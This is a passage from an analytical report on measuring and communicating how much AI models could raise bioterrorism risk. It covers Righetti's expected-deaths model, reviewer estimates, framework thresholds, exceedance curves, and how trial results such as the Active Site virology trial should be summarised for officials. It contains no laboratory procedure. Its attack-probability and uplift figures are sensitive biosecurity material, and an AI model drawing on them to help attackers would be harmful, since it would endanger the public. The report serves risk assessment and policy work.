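Multiplying a 0.15 percent yearly chance of an attack by an average of 2.5 million deaths per attack gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. With the AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, compared with the 14,000 Righetti reports.

The difference comes from the method. Righetti gives each parameter a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run produces a figure for deaths per year, and the median is 2,000. The 0.15 percent also appears to be a median, but the 2.5 million is a mean, so multiplying them mixes two kinds of average.

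A few very high results can raise the mean far above the median. Suppose five runs give 100, 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths a year. The median is 2,000, but the mean is 22,520. If the highest result were 1 million instead, the median would still be 2,000 and the mean would be 202,520.

Deaths per epidemic are skewed in the same way. Righetti's range is 100,000 to 10 million. If the values follow a lognormal curve, a skewed shape the model uses for many inputs, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15 percent by the median gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000.

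Strictly, then, the headline figures are not expected deaths, because an expected value is a mean. The published 90 percent ranges allow a rough estimate of the means if the results are also lognormal. With the AI, the range is 1,200 to 305,000:

Spread: ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

Mean ÷ median: e^(1.68² ÷ 2) ≈ 4.1

Mean: 4.1 × 14,000 ≈ 57,000 deaths a year

The same calculation without the AI gives about 8,000 deaths a year. The ratio is still about 7, but the increase is about 49,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. These means are uncertain because they depend on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, where death tolls are highest. They are still closer to what a decision-maker needs, since comparing average harm with average cost requires a mean.

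Neither figure describes a typical year. Even with the AI, the model implies no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100.

### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to estimate every parameter and then give overall judgements that could differ from the model's results. They had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. The table compares the central estimates.

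| Estimate | Author | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without the AI | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with the AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Change in yearly chance | 7 times, +0.9 points | 6 times, +0.5 points | 3 times, +0.4 points |
| Deaths per year without the AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year with the AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Change in deaths per year | 7 times, +12,000 | 4 times, +6,000 | 1.4 times, +2,000 |

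The estimates of deaths with the AI differ by a factor of two, but their ratios to the baseline range from 1.4 to 7. The experts' figures are hard to reconcile because their estimate of the yearly chance of an attack triples while their estimate of deaths hardly rises. These figures are medians from only six people, so different experts may have supplied the middle answers to the two questions.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over how many people it would enable to make a virus. The median expert thought 350,000 people would be able to do so despite the obstacles, compared with Righetti's 981,000. One reviewer doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and another thought the cost of materials would limit the increase. Three declined to raise the estimate of willingness, and one of them called raising it too speculative. With willingness unchanged, Righetti's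 figure would fall to about 0.7 percent, close to the reviewers' 0.6 percent.

They also disagreed about the baseline. The superforecasters thought attackers were more willing to try than Righetti did, and both groups thought that people without science degrees would be worse at overcoming practical obstacles. They expected the chance of an epidemic to depend on the attacker's training, while Righetti used 20 percent for everyone.

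These differences between groups are small compared with the uncertainty within them. For some parameters, individual reviewers' 90 percent ranges did not overlap. Righetti's own ranges are widest for willingness and for deaths per epidemic, where the top is 100 times the bottom. The top is 40 times the bottom for graduates' laboratory success and four times the bottom for the number of graduates. Better trials could narrow the range for laboratory success but would do little to narrow the two widest.

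### Comparing deaths with costs and thresholds

Expected deaths can be compared across very different risks. Righetti gave the reviewers the reference point of a pandemic that would kill 30 million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. That is 300,000 expected deaths a year, several times the higher estimate for the AI scenario.

Expected deaths can also be converted into money. US agencies put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, and Righetti uses $8.75 million per death. At that value, the harm from 12,000 extra deaths a year is $105 billion. A safeguard that prevented half of those deaths would be worth about $50 billion a year, which a company or government could compare with the value of the research the safeguard would block. Choosing a value per death is a moral choice, and some published values are much lower. At $1.3 million per death, the lowest value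 Righetti lists, the harm is about $16 billion a year. At $8.75 million with the estimated means, it is more than $400 billion.

Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which the summary describes as $100 billion. However, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The $100 billion is below that economic threshold, and it is the monetary value placed on lives lost. Righetti estimates that the economic damage from 12,000 epidemic deaths would be only about $7 billion.

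The scenario fits the part about deaths better, since 12,000 deaths are in the "thousands". But the definition specifies only the size of the harm, not its probability. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe whether its yearly chance was 1 percent or one in a billion, so the definition alone doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI also uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, which rules out averaging over years. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

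National risk registers keep likelihood and severity apart. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) plots each risk on a grid with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. It assesses malicious risks over two years, so yearly figures need converting first:

Without the AI: 1 − (1 − 0.0015)² ≈ 0.3 percent, in the band from 0.2 to 1 percent

With the AI: 1 − (1 − 0.0105)² ≈ 2.1 percent, in the band from 1 to 5 percent

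The AI moves the risk up by one band. Someone who forgot to convert would put the baseline below 0.2 percent, in the lowest band, and conclude that the AI moved the risk up by two bands.

Severity is harder to place. The register uses a reasonable worst case, not an average, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* mainly considers harm within the UK. If 2.5 million deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 21,000 would be in the UK. That is far above the "moderate" level, which covers up to 200 deaths according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year cannot be placed on the grid, because it combines likelihood and severity, which the grid separates.

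### Objections to the estimate

No terrorist attack has caused an epidemic of this kind, so the rate can't be calculated directly from past cases. The lack of cases is consistent with the estimate. At a constant yearly risk of 0.15 percent, the probability of 50 years without such an epidemic would be about 93 percent, and even at 1.05 percent it would be about 59 percent. For the same reason, decades of further experience might not show whether the estimate was right. Righetti instead uses comparisons with other events. Natural pandemics provide plenty of data on how many people an epidemic might kill, but past violence is a much weaker guide to how many people would try to cause one.

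A related complaint is that a figure like 1.05 percent is falsely precise, because its inputs are partly guesses. One input even differs between Righetti's tables. Practical success for graduates and everyone else is 33 percent in the summary and 26 percent in later tables. (The summary also mislabels these success rates as the share of attackers caught or stopped.) Using 33 percent would raise the yearly chance with the AI from about 1.1 to 1.4 percent. That change is small compared with the published range of 0.15 to 12.75 percent, so rounding to "about 1 percent" would lose nothing.

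Righetti replies that critics can use explicit numbers to see which assumption they reject and change it, which is hard to do with a phrase like "serious risk". That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. The ranges may also be too narrow, because they reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model's structure.

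Unlike floods, terrorists also respond to what others do. If a company adds safeguards, some attackers will look for another AI system, and others will turn to explosives. If an attack or a news story draws attention to a method, more people may try it. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, which a fixed yearly rate would have missed. The model allows for some adaptation by making willingness rise with the chance of success, but Righetti chose the doubling by judgement. The model also doesn't account for attackers who switch to another AI system or weapon, which weakens any claim about how many deaths one company's safeguards would prevent. It seems best to treat each estimate as applying only to a particular set of safeguards, and to redo it when they change.

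A single average can also hide a small chance of catastrophe. An average of 14,000 deaths a year could mean 14,000 every year or 1.4 million once a century. A health service could plan for the steady toll, but the single epidemic might overwhelm it. In an example Righetti gave the reviewers, an attack has a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million (the report misprints it as 1.4 million), and 96 percent of it comes from the least likely outcome. In the historical data, leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowers most estimates of the average from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

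Finally, large death tolls may not affect readers in proportion to their size. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity or, when the numbers are human lives, psychic numbing. In a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The survey didn't ask about human deaths, but a reader may well feel much the same about 14,000 deaths as about 52,000, which is Righetti's estimate if AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. A death toll may therefore fail to convey the scale of a risk by itself, though this matters less in cost-benefit analysis, where the arithmetic gives each death the same weight.

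### A curve of probability against death toll

Safety engineers often draw an exceedance curve instead of reporting a single average. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows the yearly chance of an event that kills at least that many people. The curve falls from left to right because an event that kills at least 10 million people is less likely than one that kills at least 10,000.

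The table gives points on three such curves. The curves combine Righetti's yearly probabilities, the ranges for deaths per epidemic, and an assumed lognormal distribution of death tolls. The last column covers the case where AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, which raises the top of the range from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

| Deaths in one epidemic | Without the AI | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find viruses |
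|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.14% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| At least 1 million | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| At least 10 million | 0.008% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| At least 100 million | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.07% |

The yearly chance of an epidemic is similar in the two AI scenarios, at 1.05 and 1.3 percent, but the chance of at least 10 million deaths is about seven times as high in the last column. Expected deaths reflect this change, rising from 14,000 to 52,000, but they don't show that most of the added risk comes from the largest epidemics.

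The curve also gives expected deaths per year, which equal the area under it when it is plotted on linear axes. A government could set different limits for different death tolls, for example by accepting a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths but not a 0.1 percent chance of 10 million.

A curve is harder to read than one number, and it requires estimates for the largest epidemics, where evidence is thinnest. The figures for 100 million deaths depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. Each curve would also have to be a wide band to show the uncertainty. The top of Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with the AI is 85 times the bottom, and that doesn't include uncertainty about the death toll.

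## How to write an uplift result for a decision-maker

An official deciding on a safeguard will probably rely on a summary rather than read a full trial report or rerun Righetti's simulation. The summary's writer has to choose which figures to include and in what order. Medical researchers have long had rules for this. The newer standards for AI evaluation are partly based on those rules but mostly leave the choice between relative and absolute figures to the writer.

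### What medicine asks for

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist that many medical journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow. For outcomes with two possible results, such as having a stroke or not, a report that follows it gives the result in each group, the effect in both absolute and relative terms, and a measure of precision such as a confidence interval. Readers who are told that a drug "halves the risk" therefore also learn what the risk was.

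Authors don't always comply. Alonso-Coello and colleagues cite an analysis of leading medical journals in which 68 percent of trials and cohort studies (which follow groups of people over time) left absolute risks out of the abstract. About half of those articles didn't report them anywhere. In a separate analysis, only 4 percent of systematic reviews included both relative and absolute estimates in the abstract. These figures are more than a decade old, but they suggest that a rule for full articles does little to help someone who reads only the abstract.

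GRADE, a system for rating and summarising medical evidence, usually gives counts per 1,000 people in its summary tables. For the blood pressure drug described earlier, a GRADE table would show 15 strokes per 1,000 mild-risk patients over five years without the drug and 9 with it, or 6 fewer. A second row would show 200 and 120 for moderate-risk patients, or 80 fewer. Both rows would also give the risk ratio of 0.6. Separate rows stop readers from applying one group's difference to another. GRADE tables should also present benefits and harms in the same format, which prevents mismatched framing. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence from high to very low.

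The drug facts box is a one-page table for patients, similar to a nutrition label, that compares outcomes for people who took a drag with outcomes for people who did not. Its designers, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, tested it with H. Gilbert Welch in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants saw real drug advertisements with either the box or the usual small print. In the first trial, 68 percent of those with the box chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 percent of the others. In the second, 72 percent correctly stated how much a statin lowered the risk, compared with 9 percent.

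These trials had right answers, unlike the statin experiment by Carling and colleagues, which could show that a format changed people's choices but not which choices were better. In the first box trial, one heartburn drug was more effective, so the result suggests that a clear table can improve a decision as well as change it.

However, the box uses phrases such as "5 more women get…", and Trevena and colleagues report that people think a risk is smaller when it is shown as an increase on top of a baseline. That may be a welcome correction for a common side effect, but it could reassure people too much about a rare catastrophe.

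### What the AI standards ask for

| Standard | Written for | What it asks for on the size of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Randomised trials in medicine | Result in each group, absolute effect, relative effect and precision |
| GRADE | Summaries of medical evidence | Risk in each group, difference, relative effect, intervals and a certainty rating |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks for AI models | Summary statistics of the evaluator's choice, uncertainty and a baseline |
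| 2026 trial guidelines | Randomised trials of how AI affects people | Effect in original units, a standardised effect such as an odds ratio, and intervals |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point, for how clearly a developer reports its tests. It covers benchmarks, in which a model answers questions alone, and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. For benchmarks, it suggests that the average and best scores will usually be the most informative, because a single dangerous answer may matter even if the average answer is harmless. It otherwise lets evaluators choose the statistic, but they must briefly justify their choice to get full credit.

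In the sample text, a fictional developer lists five warning signs, any three of which would raise its model's risk rating. One is "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points". The developer also predicts that users will find ways to get a "~1.3x boost" from the model within months. A reader can't tell whether that boost would be enough to reach the 30-point threshold. If novices score 20 percent without the model and 40 percent with it, a 1.3-fold boost raises the second score to 52 percent, and the uplift rises from 20 to 32 points. If the scores are 10 and 25 percent, the same boost raises the uplift from 15 to only 22.5 points.

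Like Amazon's 10-point rule, this threshold is set in percentage points, so it can miss a large relative rise. An increase from 1 to 30 percent is thirtyfold, but at 29 points it would fall just short of the threshold.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers uplift trials, and one of its 33 guidelines is to report the effect in "original units", along with a standardised effect size, a 95 percent interval and a p-value. For a task that people pass or fail, "original units" presumably means percentage points, but the guideline doesn't specify this. Its suggested standardised measure for such a task is the odds ratio, which readers often mistake for a risk ratio. Researchers could therefore follow this guideline without stating how many times as likely success became.

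The guidelines also offer a one-sentence template that reviewers can use to check a claim. It has blanks for the population, the type of AI access, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period, and it ends with a warning about generalising. These are good items to include, but the template has no blank for the baseline and doesn't specify a unit for the effect. A writer could fill it in with the odds ratio of 4.16 from the Scale AI and SecureBio study and leave out the accuracies of 5 and 17 percent, which readers need to interpret the ratio.

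Neither document itself recommends reporting both a ratio and a difference, but both refer readers to CONSORT, which does. It would be simpler if the next version of each document directly recommended reporting both, along with the success rate in each group.

### A one-page summary of the Active Site trial

The following table shows CONSORT's two kinds of effect in the plain layout of a drug facts box, using results from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

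| Item | Result or description |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods |
| AI systems | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, June to August 2025, without safety filters |
| Comparison | Internet only, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked |
| Task | Complete three core steps for making a harmless virus within eight weeks |
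| Success without AI | 6.6 per 100 (5 of 76 people) |
| Success with AI | 5.2 per 100 (4 of 77 people) |
| Difference | 1.4 fewer per 100 (95% interval: 9.9 fewer to 6.9 more) |
| Ratio | 0.79 (95% interval: 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Other evidence | The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 smaller steps |
| What the trial could easily miss | A rise from 6.6 to about 12 per 100, which it had only a 36% chance of detecting |
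| Not measured | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps into one project, newer models, willingness to attack, attack probability, deaths |

The table gives the actual counts because rates alone can mislead in a small trial. Rounded to whole numbers, the rates become 7 and 5 per 100, which makes the gap look like 2 instead of 1.4. Counts per 1,000 (66 and 52), as in GRADE, would avoid this, but a hurried reader might think thousands of people took part.

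Summaries rarely include the row on what the trial could miss, but an official needs it to interpret a result of "no significant difference". Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. At this baseline, that means the trial would have missed a near doubling of the success rate about two times in three.

Without the last row, an official could also mistake the success rate for the chance that a novice could build a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk, and that people who can do the separate steps may not be able to set up a laboratory or run a whole project.

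A GRADE-style certainty rating would also help, and the 2026 guidelines recommend evidence profiles of this kind. The trial would probably rate low as evidence about attackers. Only nine people completed the core steps, so the estimate is imprecise. It is also indirect, because the participants were volunteers making a harmless virus.

### Three one-sentence versions

Many readers will see only one sentence. An alarming version could be:

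"AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks used to make viruses."

A reassuring version could be:

"In the largest trial of its kind, novices with AI were 21 percent less likely to succeed than those without it."

Both sentences use real results. The first relies on the pooled estimate for a "typical" task, which also draws on basic skills such as pipetting, and leaves out the interval, which includes the possibility of no effect. The second uses the planned main outcome, but the 21 percent comes entirely from four people succeeding instead of five.

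A sound version is longer:

"In an eight-week trial in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed the core steps for making a harmless virus. This result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points or raising it by 7."

The counts show how little data there is, and the interval shows that readers can't conclude either that AI helps or that it doesn't. The sentence also names the task and the date, so readers shouldn't mistake it for a finding about current models or real weapons. A second sentence, if there is room, should say that the AI group got further on most of the smaller steps, which the main outcome alone doesn't show.

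The abstract by Hong and colleagues is more balanced than either misleading version, but it concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. "The trial did not detect an increase" would be safer, at least for the core steps.

### Matching the unit to the decision

Someone choosing between two models, or checking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, should look at task success. Converting it into attack probability requires guessing how many people would attack and how they would fare at later steps. If those guesses are the same for both models, they can't change which model ranks as riskier. If one model helps more with laboratory work and the other with planning, comparing them requires testing each step.

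Attack probability is the better unit for deciding on safeguards, because many safeguards don't affect test scores. Developers often remove a model's filters before a trial to find out what the model can do, so the score is the same whether the public version has strong filters or none. Mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA might stop a real attacker, but it doesn't change how many volunteers pass a laboratory test.

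To judge whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks, a decision-maker needs an estimate of the expected deaths it would prevent. Suppose a restriction on biology questions would slow some medical research and cut the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. If an attack would kill 50,000 people on average, the restriction prevents 100 expected deaths a year, which might not be enough to justify slowing the research. If an attack would kill 5 million, the restriction prevents 10,000, which very likely would be enough.

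Trials can measure task success directly, but the other two units also depend on assumptions, which should appear beside the number, not in an appendix.

| Figure | Assumption to print beside it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attack probability | Type of attack, place and period | A figure that includes laboratory accidents or covers two years is not comparable with one that doesn't |
| Attack probability | How many people would try, with and without AI | Righetti assumes that AI doubles willingness in everyone except biologists with doctorates; without that doubling, the yearly chance would fall from about 1.1% to 0.7% |
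| Attack probability | How the trial result carries over to attackers | If volunteers rise from 10% to 20%, attackers who start at 1% would reach 2% if the ratio carries over, or 11% if the difference does |
| Attack probability | Chances of success at steps nobody tested | One step that nobody can pass cancels the gains at all the others |
| Attack probability | Safeguards in place and other AI systems available | Attackers may switch to another system |
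| Expected deaths | All of the above, and the range of deaths per attack | The rarest and largest attacks may account for most of the total |
| Expected deaths | Whether the figure is a mean or a median | Righetti's median of 14,000 a year corresponds to a mean of roughly 57,000 |
| Expected deaths | Value per death, if the figure is in money | Published values put the same 12,000 deaths at $16 billion or $105 billion |

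If there is room to state only one assumption, it should be the one most likely to change the decision. For Righetti's attack probability, that is probably the assumed doubling of willingness, because several reviewers disagreed with it and no trial can test it.

### Which figure to put first

Absolute figures can make a sharp rise in a catastrophic risk look small, although medical advice generally favours them. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people from 0.001 to 0.01 percent. "An increase of 0.009 percentage points" sounds negligible, but the risk is ten times as high, and expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 a year. The ratio also makes a trend easier to spot. If each of the next two generations of models brought another tenfold rise, the yearly chance would reach 1 percent.

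An absolute figure can convey how serious the risk is if it is given in another unit, such as expected deaths, since readers are unlikely to dismiss 900 extra expected deaths a year. But this requires an estimate of the death toll. Without one, the tenfold rise is useful because the small increase in percentage points doesn't convey the same warning.

A second argument for ratios is that the baseline is often the least certain number. Alonso-Coello and colleagues note that relative effects in medicine are on average more consistent than absolute ones, so an analyst might trust a ratio such as "five times" over any particular percentage. But evidence from medical trials may not apply to forecasts of attacks. Righetti and the reviewers, for example, agreed more closely on how many deaths a year to expect with AI than on how many times AI had multiplied that number.

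An official can't act on a ratio alone, even when it is more certain than the absolute gain. A fivefold rise means a gain of 0.04 percentage points if the baseline is 0.01 percent, 0.4 points if it is 0.1 percent, and 4 points if it is 1 percent. A summary can list all three, as GRADE does with separate rows for patients at different risk. An official who would act on any gain above 0.1 points can see that the decision depends on whether the baseline is nearer 0.01 or 0.1 percent, and can ask for better evidence on the baseline.

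The other objection to leading with a ratio is that the baseline tends to get lost. Journalists and ministers repeat the first number, and physicians in one experiment were swayed by a relative figure even when they had the baseline. A writer who uses a ratio should put the baseline in the same sentence, but that sentence will be hardly shorter than one giving the risks with and without AI.

The best opening is usually the pair of risks, as in "from 0.15 to 1.05 percent a year". From these, the reader can work out both the sevenfold increase and the rise of 0.9 percentage points, and a headline writer can't easily quote one risk without the other. Trevena and colleagues also recommend giving the absolute risks, with the increase beside them if possible. For very rare attacks with very large death tolls, the next figure should be expected deaths or, if nobody can estimate them, the ratio of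 the two risks.

This advice relies on experiments with patients, doctors and members of health authorities, and security officials may respond to numbers differently. According to the AI guidelines, nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research. The drug facts box trials offer a good design for testing a summary of AI risk. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read either the one-page table or an ordinary abstract, then ask them questions with right answers, such as whether the Active Site trial rules out a doubling of the success rate.
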